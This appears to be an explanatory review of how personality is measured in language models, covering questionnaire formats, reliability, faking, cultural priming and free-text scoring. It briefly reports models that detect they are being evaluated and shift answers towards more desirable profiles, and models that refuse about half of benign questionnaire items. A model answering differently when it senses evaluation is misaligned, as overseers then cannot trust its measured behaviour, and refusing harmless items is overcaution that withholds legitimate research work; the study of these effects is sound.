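# Measuring personality in language models across cultures with fixed answers and free text

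## What is being measured when a language model is given a personality test?

Researchers use personality tests written by psychologists for people on language models, which are programs that generate text. They send the model a prompt (the text it has to respond to), collect its output and convert it into scores on traits such as agreeableness. In an early study from 2022, Miotto and colleagues gave two psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers now use language models as tutors and support agents, roles in which manner matters to users, and some social scientists use them as stand-ins for human respondents.

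Researchers get personality scores in two ways. In a closed format, the model picks from fixed answers. In free-form elicitation, it replies in its own words and a person, often helped by another program, scores the text. The two methods often give different scores, and both sets of scores change with the country, language and situation in the prompt.

A trait is a tendency that holds across situations. Snapping at a waiter once may only reflect a bad day, but someone who snaps at waiters, colleagues and relatives for years is low in agreeableness. Most of the studies use the Big Five, a model that places everyone on a scale for each of five broad traits. Psychologists derived these traits by statistically grouping the words people use to describe themselves. For example, people described as hard-working are usually also described as prepared and seldom as messy, so those words belong to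 the same trait. The five traits are openness (such as ordering an unfamiliar dish), conscientiousness (filing a tax return early), extraversion (organising a party), agreeableness (staying afterwards to wash up) and neuroticism (lying awake over something one said).

Real data are messier than these examples. Chapman and Goldberg (2017), in *Act-Frequency Signatures of the Big Five*, asked people in one community how often they had performed each of 400 everyday acts over the past year. Some links were predictable, such as emotionally stable people taking fewer tranquillisers. Others were odd, such as the one between intellect (roughly, openness) and lounging around the house without clothes. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, a later study of how values relate to behaviour, cites similar work on 200 behaviours. In that work,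 the ten acts most closely tied to each trait correlated with it at an average of only 0.18 for emotional stability and 0.36 for extraversion, where 1 would be a perfect match. A single act is therefore weak evidence of a trait, and so is a single reply from a model. Tests address this by asking many questions. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, and the two common versions of another questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, have 120 and 300.

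### One situation in four formats

*Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) illustrates free-form testing with a question about a friend who cancels weekend plans. The table shows that question and the paper's sample reply beside three closed versions of the same situation. The closed versions are illustrations and don't come from any published test.

| Format | What the model receives | What comes back |
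|---|---|---|
| Likert self-report | "I stay friendly when people cancel on me." Rate how accurate this is, from 1 to 5. | A number, say 4 |
| Multiple-choice scenario | "A friend cancels your weekend plans at the last minute. What do you do?" (a) Suggest another date. (b) Say it is fine and leave it there. (c) Go quiet until they apologise. (d) Tell them they are unreliable. | A letter, say (a) |
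| Comparative forced choice | Which is truer of you: "I stay friendly when people cancel on me" or "I keep to a plan once I have made it"? | One of the two statements |
| Open question | The scenario's question, with no answers to pick from | "I'd tell them it's okay and suggest another time to hang out." |

The Likert version asks the model to describe itself. In a typical set-up, which *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) prints in full, the prompt lists characteristics that may or may not apply and tells the model to return a number. The scenario, unlike the Likert version, requires the model to deal with a cancelled weekend, but limits it to actions the test's author thought of.

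The comparative version pairs a statement about agreeableness with one about conscientiousness, so a respondent cannot fully agree with both. It works best when both statements sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a test of 30 such pairs in which the two statements never differ by more than 0.18 points on a nine-point scale of desirability. The open question has no ready-made answers, so someone has to decide which trait a reply shows before scoring it. In the sample reply, suggesting another time could show kindness (agreeableness), a wish for company (extraversion) or calm (low neuroticism).

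The phrase "forced choice" has more than one meaning. Psychometricians use it only for choosing between statements, as in the third row of the table, while much of the work on language models uses it for any closed format. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a study of a test of political views, uses it for an extra line in the prompt, such as "you have to pick one option". Without that line, all ten models often failed to give a valid answer to the test's 62 propositions, and four of them never gave one.

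*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) uses "forced choice" to mean picking one of three ways of handling one's feelings in a scenario. When the model instead rated all three options from 1 to 5, every significant correlation with the Big Five kept its direction. This offers some reassurance that picking and rating agree for a single set of options, but the comparison did not cover pairs of statements matched for desirability. *FATE-5* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which switching from Likert ratings to forced choice substantially changed the personality estimates. The two results may not contradict each other, because "forced choice" does not always refer to the same format.

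### The assistant, the persona and the population

Whatever the test's format, the score can describe the assistant's default character, a persona assigned in the prompt, or a simulated population.

A chat model's default character is how it behaves when nobody has told it to be someone else. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some reason to treat this as one character among many that a model can produce. The study used prompts to elicit 275 roles, from editor to jester, and asked 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. It then computed a direction for each role from the model's internal activity and examined where the default assistant fell among them.

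When a model is given a persona, the prompt defines who is answering. Okada and colleagues invented 50 people with known Big Five profiles, so they could check whether a test recovered each profile. This check is not possible for the model's default character, because nobody knows its true profile beforehand.

A simulated population is a collection of outputs meant to reproduce the spread of scores among, say, Brazilians. Dey and colleagues tell the model to imagine that it is someone "born and raised in" a given country and name two of that country's norms, which is called cultural priming. They then generate as many sets of answers as there are people in the human comparison data, which is 98 for Saudi Arabia and 212,625 for the United States.

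Adding one short sentence to the prompt can change whether a test measures a model's default character or a persona. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) ran the 120-statement IPIP-NEO with and without the line "Answer as if you were a person", which was included because some models otherwise replied that, as an AI, they could not make such assessments. The line produced usable answers, but strictly speaking they are the answers of a persona that the prompt describes only as human.

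A well-known study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), gave models both the 300-statement IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory. It found high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025). But the study needed a sample of respondents, which it created by putting random persona descriptions into the prompt. If a description says "talkative" and the model rates itself talkative in one statement after another, its answers may agree with one another because they all follow the description. The finding is therefore about models playing assigned personas, and isn't evidence that eight chat models have a measurable personality of their own.

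The opposite mistake is to use a general chat model's scores to describe the groups it was told to simulate. Lin (2025) warns against this in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Suppose a model scores as very agreeable when told that it is Brazilian. The score could reflect something in its training text about Brazil, or it could reflect the model's usual politeness as an assistant. Running the same items with no country in the prompt would help to tell which.

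Lin lists treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants among the common errors. This matters for personality tests because differences between simulated people shrink when their answers are sampled independently and averaged. Dey and colleagues compute the probability of each answer option and sample answers from those probabilities, and their test has 100 questions per trait for each country. If answers to a single question have a standard deviation of 1 point and the draws are independent, the average over 100 questions has a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1 points. The simulated citizens would therefore have nearly identical average scores. Real people's averages differ more because a talkative person tends to be talkative across many questions.

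It is unclear whether giving each simulated citizen a fuller biography would fix that. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that more elaborate descriptions made personas less distinct from one another, both inside the model and in its behaviour. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) claims in its subtitle that a more detailed and realistic profile "Is All You Need". It holds one DeepSeek model fixed and tests whether prompted personas are consistent, identifiable and collectively similar to human populations, but does not study the model's inherent traits. Both papers may be right, since a detailed persona could be more consistent in itself but less distinct from other personas.

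### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test by a few standard properties. A test has reliability if the score stays about the same when the test is repeated or reworded, and if answers to different questions about the same trait are consistent. Construct validity is the accumulated evidence that a score reflects the quality it is named after (the construct) and not something else, such as a tendency to choose answers that make the test-taker look good. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the test, such as whether a model that scores as agreeable gives way in an argument.

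Lin explains that the correlation between a test and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.40, the highest observable correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the underlying relationship is perfect. Among people, the second edition of the Big Five Inventory has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, so the highest observable correlation is roughly 0.87 to 0.92.

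Reliability only sets an upper limit on how well a score can predict, and a perfectly reliable score can still predict nothing. A model generates text by choosing among likely next words, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word, so a repeated test returns almost the same answers whether or not they mean anything. A model that rated every statement 4 would also be perfectly repeatable, and Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading each time because its scale goes no higher. Familiar questions can also make answers stable without making them meaningful, since the standard inventories are all over the web and probably in the training data.

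Jung and colleagues show the gap between reliability and prediction in 17 models, though with tests of sexism, racism and moral values rather than the Big Five. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency far more, and one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. Still, the scores were related to one another much as expected in theory. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47.

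Then the researchers had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people moving house and give advice on moral dilemmas. The test scores correlated weakly or even negatively with what the models did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote letters for women full of words about their warmth. One explanation Jung and colleagues offer is that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. They used only one task for each quality, so a different task might have matched the scores better. Even so, the rewording check and the 0.47 alone would have made the tests look reasonably sound.

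They also point out that standard validation methods, such as checking that answers fall into the expected five groups, rely on differences between respondents, and nobody has settled whether a language model is one respondent or a whole population. Lin asks whether models have the attribute at all. The test item "I worry about the future" presupposes a self that persists and has something to lose, and no one has established either for current models. It seems safest to read the scores as expressed traits, meaning the levels that a scoring method assigns to a model's output, with no claim about an inner disposition. Okada and colleagues similarly read their scores as response tendencies under standardised prompts.

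### One trait model everywhere, or each society's own

Researchers who compare traits across cultures first have to choose between two approaches. In the universal approach, they apply one trait model everywhere and look for differences in the scores. In the indigenous approach, they start from the trait concepts a society already has. They collect the words its members use to describe one another and see which words go together, without fixing the number of traits in advance.

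Most work with language models takes a universal approach to personality, often without discussion. Even a study of programmers' moods, *Using social media and personality traits to assess software developers’ emotional polarity*, includes as routine background the view that five dimensions cover most of personality in any language or culture. In support of this view, Dey and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which the five-part structure holds up while national averages differ. Comparing Japan with Brazil also requires a common measure. However, Jorma Kuusinen of the University of Jyväskylä found six dimensions among Finns in 1969, including trustworthiness and tolerance, and these do not map neatly onto the five. An indigenous model like this may fit its own society better, but its scores have no obvious counterpart elsewhere.

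Even with the traits fixed, someone has to decide which behaviour counts towards which trait. Dey and colleagues suggest that assertiveness may reflect openness in the United States and seem disruptive in Japan. *Lower Trait Stability, Stronger Normative Beliefs, Habitual Phone Use*, a study of students' phone habits, uses the Big Five Inventory and counts assertiveness towards extraversion. If the assignment can vary within one country, it is not safe to assume that it holds across six. Similarly, where courtesy demands that everyone say "no problem" when a friend cancels, saying it reveals little about how agreeable the speaker is.

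Dey and colleagues use the Big Five in every country and localise only the scenarios. Their method can therefore detect when a model differs from the Japanese average on agreeableness, but it cannot measure a trait that Japanese people care about and the Big Five leaves out.

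## How do fixed answers become a trait score, and what distorts them?

After choosing a trait model, a researcher has to turn the numbers or letters from a closed test into a score for each trait. The arithmetic is simple for rating scales, but small decisions about wording, order and format can change the scores a lot.

### From ratings to an average

*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, in which models answer as fictional characters, scores traits in the usual way. It uses the IPIP-50, a questionnaire with ten statements for each Big Five trait. The model rates each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Agreeing with a positively keyed statement raises the trait score, as "I am the life of the party" does for extraversion, while agreeing with a negatively keyed one, such as "I don't talk a lot", lowers it. The researchers therefore subtract the ratings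 of negatively keyed statements from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5, and then average the ten ratings for each trait.

Suppose a model gives a 4 to "I am the life of the party", a 5 to "I start conversations", a 2 to "I don't talk a lot" and a 3 to "I keep in the background". Reversing the last two ratings gives 4, 5, 4 and 3, which average 4.0, a fairly extraverted score.

Researchers can get a rating from a model in more than one way. Companies that sell access to their models often return only the text, so the researcher gets one sampled number per question. Okada and colleagues told their models to return a single integer and resent the question, up to three times, if the reply contained anything they could not read. With an open model, researchers can also look up the probability of every option. If a model puts 50% on a rating of 5, 10% on a 4 and 40% on a 1, its most probable answer is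 5, its average answer is 3.3, and a single sample will be a 1 two times out of five. "The model's rating" in a paper could mean any of these.

Reverse-keyed statements are meant to catch respondents who agree with everything. A model that answered 4 to all ten extraversion statements in the IPIP-50 would score 3.0, the midpoint, because five of them are reverse-keyed. The protection is weaker where the keys are unbalanced. Eight of the ten statements on emotional stability (low neuroticism) are reverse-keyed, so answering 4 to all of them gives 2.4. Only three of the openness statements are reverse-keyed, so the same answers give 3.4. A model that gave 4 regardless of the statement would therefore appear slightly anxious and slightly open-minded.

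An average also counts every statement equally, although some reveal much more than others. Nearly everyone would agree with "Respect others", so agreeing says little about how agreeable the respondent is. Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind tests such as the SAT, handles this by estimating how each statement behaves. It gives a statement a loading, *a*, for how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and a set of thresholds, κ, for how much of the trait it takes to reach each rating. If θ is the respondent's trait level, with 0 as the average, then

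P(rating of *k* or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*θ − κ))

where κ is the threshold for that rating. A respondent one unit above average has a 73% chance of passing a threshold of 0 when the loading is 1, but only a 27% chance of passing a threshold of 2. The software works backwards from everyone's answers to the loadings, thresholds and trait levels that fit them best.

A trait score also depends on the model answering the questions. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, gave several questionnaires to GPT-3.5 and seven small open models. On average, the models refused 53.9% of the Big Five Inventory questions when they could reply in their own words, and 30.8% when they were given lettered options. A trait score from such a test reflects only the questions the model answered, which may not be typical of the rest.

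### Wording and the order of the options

Okada and colleagues cite several papers from 2024 in which small changes to a prompt or its formatting altered the answers substantially. In the title of one, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli call self-assessment tests "unreliable measures of LLM personality". Okada and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper in which researchers found some stability when they resampled the answers extensively.

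In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) reworded questionnaires in ten ways and gave them to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen-2.5-7B's neuroticism score on a 50-statement questionnaire averaged 45.0 across the rewordings, with a standard deviation of 18.1. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two rewordings picked at random would differ by about 20 points on average. Its agreeableness score varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.9.

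A longer questionnaire, the 120-statement IPIP-NEO, halved the spread for neuroticism to 9.0 but slightly increased the spread for extraversion. The same model also scored differently on the two questionnaires. Qwen's extraversion was 47.5 on one and 66.7 on the other, so anyone comparing models across papers has to check which questionnaire each paper used.

Some of this spread may come from the rewrites rather than the model. One rewrite of "I have a vivid imagination" was "I tend to daydream and mentally explore possibilities", and a sensible person could agree with the first and not the second. Comparing models with people helps separate the two causes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave reworded scales to both. They report that the models answered inconsistently across the versions, and that the models'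 scores also varied more than people's when the same test was repeated. Jung and colleagues' models were more consistent under rewording, though on tests of other qualities. The difference may come from the tests, the models or how far the rewrites strayed from the originals.

Ma and colleagues also kept the questions unchanged and added one line to the prompt, such as an instruction to act as an AI assistant with an identifiable temperament. Across ten such lines, Qwen's neuroticism had a standard deviation of 11.2, but the average was 44.6, almost the same as before. An easy remedy may therefore be to run a test under several prompts and report the average and the spread. Ma and colleagues instead prefer a score computed partly from the model's internal activity. This score varied least in their comparison, but computing it requires access that companies rarely give to outsiders.

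In Lee and colleagues' tests, as in Jung and colleagues', reversing the answer options affected answers more than rewording the questions. Paraphrasing changed 22.9% of answers to the Big Five Inventory, while reversing the options changed 62.0%. A model that tends to pick the first option rates itself 5 when the list starts with "very accurate" and 1 when it starts with "very inaccurate", and a researcher who tries only one order would not detect this.

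### Situations in place of self-description

Lee and colleagues concluded that self-description was part of the problem, so they built TRAIT, a test that uses situations instead. They started with 71 questionnaire statements, 44 from the Big Five Inventory and 27 from a test of three socially hostile traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions that were more specific. For instance, "I'm outgoing and sociable" became a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones.

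For each description, they drew 20 everyday situations at random from a large database of common-sense knowledge. GPT-4 then picked the five most relevant and wrote a scenario around each, producing 8,000 scenarios in total, 1,000 for each of the eight traits. Each scenario has four possible answers, two that suit someone high in the trait and two that suit someone low in it. In a sample of 200 items, two psychology professionals correctly told high answers from low ones 97.5% of the time.

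Lee and colleagues score a model by arranging the answer options in two orders and averaging each answer's probability across them. Suppose a high answer gets 50% and a low answer 30% when the high answer comes first, but the high answer gets 20% and the low answer 60% when the low answer comes first. The high answer is more likely in the first order, but it averages 35% across both orders and the low answer averages 45%, so the low answer counts as the model's choice. The trait score is the percentage of scenarios in which a high answer has the highest average probability.

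The table shows averages across the eight models for TRAIT, two standard questionnaires and Anthropic-Eval, a set of 8,000 yes-or-no statements written by a language model. Lower is better in every column.

| Test | Refusals in free text | Changes after reordering options | Changes after paraphrase | Changes after a new prompt template | Average of the three kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
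| Big Five Inventory | 53.9% | 62.0% | 22.9% | 37.2% | 40.7% |
| IPIP-NEO, 300 statements | 49.5% | 62.3% | 24.5% | 44.5% | 43.8% |
| Anthropic-Eval | 41.7% | 36.7% | 27.1% | 27.2% | 30.3% |
| TRAIT | 3.1% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 31.6% | 29.8% |

The drop in refusals is large, but the gain in reliability comes almost entirely from more consistent answers when the options are reordered. TRAIT did no better than the Big Five Inventory when questions were paraphrased, and its overall average is barely better than that of Anthropic-Eval, which still relies on self-description. Part of TRAIT's improvement over the rating scales comes from having fewer answers to switch between. A model answering at random would change 80% of its answers on a five-point scale but only 50% on yes-or-no questions. On TRAIT it would change 75%, or 50% if only switches between high and low count.

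In a more persuasive check, Lee and colleagues told the models to be high or low in a trait and looked at whether the score moved the right way. It did in 77.5% of cases with TRAIT's Big Five scenarios, against 45.0% with the Big Five Inventory. TRAIT is also large enough to show small differences. With 1,000 scenarios per trait, chance alone moves a percentage by about 3 points either way, if the scenarios are independent. Lee and colleagues also compared successive versions of one open model. Training on example instructions raised agreeableness by 22.9 points, and further training on people's preferences between answers added only 0.6.

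A single scenario also reveals little about a model's traits. Each description appears in five scenarios, so a model with a firm trait should give five high answers or five low ones. For narcissism, 61.2% of the sets of five answers were unanimous. For extraversion, only 13.9% were, and 53.1% split three to two. Five tosses of a fair coin split three to two 62.5% of the time, so the models' answers on extraversion were not much more consistent than chance.

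Some of the scenarios may also measure something other than the intended trait. In one, a user says that walking clears their mind but inviting friends makes it social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do. Lee and colleagues count "Start solo walks" as a low-extraversion answer, but it also respects the user's wishes. Models trained as assistants scored lower on extraversion than models without that training (32.8 against 46.9), and some of that gap could be attentiveness to what the user said.

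### Answers that look good

Socially desirable responding means giving the answer that looks good instead of the one that describes actual behaviour. Averaging over option orders and adding scenarios don't deal with this problem. Okada and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Salecha and colleagues as direct evidence of it in language models. Models taking Big Five questionnaires detected that they were being evaluated, and their answers shifted towards more desirable profiles, much as people's do. Okada and colleagues find this unsurprising because developers train most chat models to be helpful and inoffensive.

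Rating scales make it easy for respondents to make themselves look good, because they can give top marks to every desirable statement. Okada and colleagues had two models rate how desirable each statement in their questionnaire is for an adult, from 1 to 9. "Respect others", "Treat all people equally" and "Complete tasks successfully" all got 9.00, and "Cut others to pieces" got 1.00.

Reverse-keyed statements catch a respondent who agrees with everything, but not one who answers to look good. That respondent agrees with "Respect others" and disagrees with "Cut others to pieces", and after reverse scoring both answers count towards high agreeableness. Because the answers are consistent with each other, the usual measure of reliability would go up.

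Psychologists invented comparative forced choice to stop people from picking answers because they sound good. Respondents choose between statements meant to sound equally good. Allen L. Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Washington, used this idea in his Personal Preference Schedule. It has 225 pairs of statements about needs such as achievement and affiliation, and he tried to match the statements in each pair by how desirable people rated them. Okada and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which forced choice reduced faking among people, especially when something important depended on the result.

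### Why counting choices is not enough

The obvious way to score such a test is to give a trait one point each time the respondent picks its statement, but then a person who is high on all five traits can get the same totals as a person who is low on all five. For example, a test might have 30 pairs in which each trait appears 12 times and both statements in every pair are desirable, with neuroticism reversed into emotional stability. Every respondent gives out exactly 30 points, so the five totals average 6 for everybody.

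Psychometricians call these scores ipsative. They can show that a respondent is more conscientious than extraverted, but not that one respondent is more conscientious than another, which a comparison between two models or countries requires.

Ipsative scores also make traits look negatively correlated. When five scores have a fixed total and equal variances, the correlations between them must average −0.25, whoever took the test. In the human data that Okada and colleagues used to design their personas, however, all ten correlations between the traits are positive once neuroticism is reverse-scored, and they range from 0.17 to 0.43.

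Thurstonian item response theory, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gets round the problem by modelling how the respondent chooses. It assumes that each statement has a utility for the respondent, μ = *a*θ, which is the statement's loading times the respondent's trait level. A negatively keyed statement has a negative loading. The choice depends on the difference between the two utilities:

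η = (μ_right − μ_left) / √2

The difference between two independent utilities varies more than a single utility does, so dividing by √2 brings the result back to the scale of a single rating. The same curve as before turns η into a probability.

In this example, persona A is one unit above average on both extraversion and conscientiousness, and persona B is one unit below average on both. All loadings are 1 or −1 and the threshold is 0. The extraversion statement is on the right.

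| Pair | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conscientiousness, positive extraversion | (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, so 50% choose right | (−1 + 1)/√2 = 0, so 50% choose right |
| Negative conscientiousness, positive extraversion | (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.41, so about 80% choose right | (−1 − 1)/√2 = −1.41, so about 20% choose right |

With two positive statements the personas are indistinguishable, although one is outgoing and organised and the other is neither. Pairing a positive statement with a negative one separates them. A positive pair measures the difference between two trait levels and a mixed pair measures their sum, so together they give each level. Unequal loadings also help. If the extraversion statement had a loading of 1.5 and the conscientiousness statement 0.5, even the positive pair would give 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B.

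Mixed pairs are the hardest to match in desirability because they usually combine a desirable statement with an undesirable one. In Okada and colleagues' ratings, "Am the life of the party" scores 6.47 for desirability, while "Need a push to get started", a negative conscientiousness statement, scores 2.78. A respondent who wanted to make a good impression would easily see which to choose.

### Nine models told to make a good impression

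Okada and colleagues tried to build one test with both properties. They took a public questionnaire of 100 statements and dropped two about voting. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement 30 times on a nine-point scale. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.993, and each model's ratings of a separate sample of 100 adjectives correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements to make the largest desirability gap within a pair as small as possible, while using each trait 12 times and each combination of traits three times. The average gap in the final test is 0.03 points.

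Okada and colleagues created 50 personas by drawing five trait levels for each, following the correlations found among humans, and turning the levels into short descriptions with words such as "extremely" and "a bit". Nine models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, played every persona. Each persona answered the same 60 statements in two formats, once as seven-point ratings and once as 30 pairs, with a seven-point scale that ran from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being much more accurate. Both formats were completed under two instructions, to be as honest as possible and to give "a really good impression", for a total of 1,800 questionnaires.

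They scored both formats with item response theory and measured faking as a standardised shift. For each trait, they subtracted each persona's honest score from its fake-good score, then divided the average of the 50 differences by their standard deviation. They set the signs so that a positive number always means a move in the desirable direction. An average shift of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 would give an effect of 2.0. A modest shift can therefore produce a large effect if all the personas shift by similar amounts.

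With ratings, every model's scores shifted in the desirable direction on every trait, and all 45 shifts, one for each model and trait, were statistically significant at the 1% level. Most models' overall shifts were above 0.5, a level that Okada and colleagues advise against accepting. They describe the shifts as similar in size to those of people told to fake their answers, although the human figures come from a meta-analysis of many different tests. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant, and the overall shifts were typically below 0.5. Some models still shifted noticeably, and larger models did not consistently shift less than smaller ones.

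Four of the 45 combinations showed a significant shift, but the other 41 could include shifts that would matter in practice. With 50 personas and a correction for running so many comparisons, a shift has to reach roughly half a standard deviation to count as significant. The fall in effect size is therefore better evidence than the fall in the number of significant results.

A test could also resist faking by being insensitive to everything. To rule this out, Okada and colleagues correlated the recovered profiles with the ones they had assigned. They treat a correlation of at least 0.50 as acceptable, and most models reached it with matched pairs, though ratings often recovered the profiles better. The comparison slightly favored ratings, since 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 choices. They recommend ratings for checking whether a model can play an assigned persona honestly, and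 matched pairs for situations that encourage the model to present itself favorably.

The final pairs leave some doubt about how much the test can measure. Okada and colleagues required at least 12 mixed pairs, in which the two statements have opposite keys, and the program produced exactly 12. All of them involve neuroticism, the one trait whose high end is undesirable. For example, "Remain calm under pressure", which has a negative key for neuroticism, is paired with "Respect others", but both statements describe an admirable person. In every pair on the test, both statements lie at the desirable end of their traits or both lie at the undesirable end.

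Suppose one persona is a unit above average on four traits and a unit below on neuroticism, and another has all the signs reversed. If the loadings are equal, the difference in utility is 0 in all 30 pairs for both personas, so the test can tell them apart only to the extent that the loadings differ. The fake-good instruction pushes towards the first profile. Some of the resistance to faking may therefore come from a scale that can barely register a general shift in that direction.

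The check on recovery only partly addresses this. About 45% of the variation in the human correlations used for the personas lies along this general good-to-bad direction. A test that missed it completely but measured everything else perfectly would still correlate with the true trait levels at about 0.74, well above the 0.50 mark. A more direct check would be to average each persona's five recovered scores, with neuroticism reversed, and see whether these averages track those of the assigned scores.

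The experiment also measures how far models' answers shift when they are told to fake. It does not measure how favorably they describe themselves without that instruction, and it provides little evidence about the default assistant. Okada and colleagues suggest applying their measure to ordinary questionnaires too. They also warn that desirability depends on culture, so anyone using the test in another language should collect new ratings. A pair balanced in one society may have an obvious right answer in another.

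### How much a change of format matters

A few other studies have put the same questions to models in two formats. According to Okada and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) found that forced choice was less sensitive to temperature than Likert ratings and distinguished better between models. These properties are useful, but they don't show that the scores are more accurate, because models could also differ consistently in how strongly they favour the nicer statement. Okada and colleagues point out that forced choice still allows this bias unless the statements are carefully matched.

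In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, two correlations between personality traits and behaviour changed little when the answer format changed. GPT-5.4 played 50 fictional characters in 500 scenarios, where the character could fake an emotion, talk itself into a different one ("deep acting") or show what it felt. The correlation between conscientiousness and deep acting was 0.60 when the model picked one option and 0.63 when it rated all three. For emotional stability, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.50.

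Picking one of three options is ipsative too, because the three shares have to add up to 100%. The study found that conscientious characters show their real feelings less often, while studies of people find the opposite. This seems to be a real feature of how GPT-5.4 plays these characters rather than a by-product of the format. The fixed total could produce such a result, because characters who choose deep acting more often must choose another option less often. But ratings have no fixed total, and the correlation was still −0.52, compared with −0.57 for choices.

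The weaker associations did not hold up as well. For agreeableness, the correlations with faking, deep acting and showing real feelings were −0.28, 0.14 and −0.07 when the model had to choose, and 0.12, 0.24 and 0.19 when it rated the options. None of the six is statistically significant, but the three from ratings are all positive, a pattern that choices could hardly produce. Ratings would produce it if agreeable characters simply rated everything higher.

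## How is personality read from free text?

In a closed test, each answer option has a score before the model answers. With free text, the researcher has to give the model something to write about and then decide how much of a trait the writing shows.

### Scenarios, stories, interviews and conversations

Scenario replies are the shortest kind of text. Dey and colleagues collect one or two sentences per scenario, which makes it easy to gather thousands of replies and compare them across models. But a single reply is weak evidence of a trait, so researchers need many.

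A story gives the scorer much more material to work with. *PersonaLLM* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early test that Dey and colleagues cite, had models write stories while playing assigned personalities. But most plots need some trouble, so a narrator may worry at length because the plot calls for it. A reader who counts that worry as neuroticism will be scoring a convention of storytelling rather than the model's personality.

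Interviews let researchers ask about a particular trait. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, wrote 20 questions for a chatbot to ask people, four for each Big Five trait. They preferred questions about real events, such as "Tell me about the last time someone asked you for help or a favor", because people tend to describe an idealised version of themselves when they answer hypothetical questions. But a chat model asked about a real event in its life can only invent one or explain that it is an AI, so researchers who interview models mostly have to use hypothetical questions.

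In a longer conversation, what one speaker reveals depends on what the other one asks. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Peters and colleagues had GPT-4 infer the traits of 600 Americans from their chats with a bot. The inferences correlated with participants' questionnaire scores at about 0.44 on average when the bot had set out to assess personality, and were least accurate when it acted as a neutral assistant. The paper also reviews a study of Chinese counselling sessions, in which models needed at least 30% of a dialogue before their estimates settled. Both studies inferred the traits of people, but the same problem probably arises with models, because a user who wants help with a spreadsheet, for example, gives an assistant few chances to show traits other than helpfulness.

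### Human raters

The most direct way to score text is to have people read it and rate the trait, usually from 1 to 5. This requires a clear definition of the trait and several raters per text, to check whether they agree. The raters must also know the society in question, because an outsider may mistake ordinary courtesy for unusual warmth.

Human rating is slow, so researchers usually rate a small sample and use it to check a faster method. Three models each answered the 3,000 questions in Dey and colleagues' test, producing 9,000 replies. Human raters scored 180 of these replies, or 2%, along with 360 replies to two other tests.

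In at least one direct comparison, people judged personality more accurately than a language model. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, Derner and colleagues (2024) collected four short texts, including a cover letter and an apology, from each of 155 Czech participants. Two outside raters, the writers' partners and GPT-4 judged the writers' traits. The partners and the raters were consistently more accurate than GPT-4, which often rated people "high" on a trait and seldom "low". The outside raters are the fairer comparison because the partners had known the writers for years.

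Raters can also all make the same mistake. Cover letters are supposed to sound conscientious, and every rater may score the author as more conscientious because of that tone. Similarly, raters may score a chat model's usual helpful tone and miss any differences underneath it.

### Similarity to graded answers

Dey and colleagues avoid rating each reply by comparing it with answers that already have scores. Each question in their test has five answers, graded from high to low on the trait. In one openness question, a man hurrying to a meeting discovers a street festival. The highest answer has him exploring it because local culture is "always worth it", and the lowest has him sticking to his route. The model never sees these answers when it writes freely. They are used only for scoring, in four steps:

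1. A small language model turns the reply and each of the five answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. The cosine similarity between the reply and each answer measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.
3. A formula turns the five similarities into five probabilities that add up to 1.
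4. The program draws scores from 1 to 5 at random with those probabilities, taking as many draws as there are people in the human comparison data.

The method requires little besides good reference answers. It runs on an ordinary computer, and its first three steps give the same result every time.

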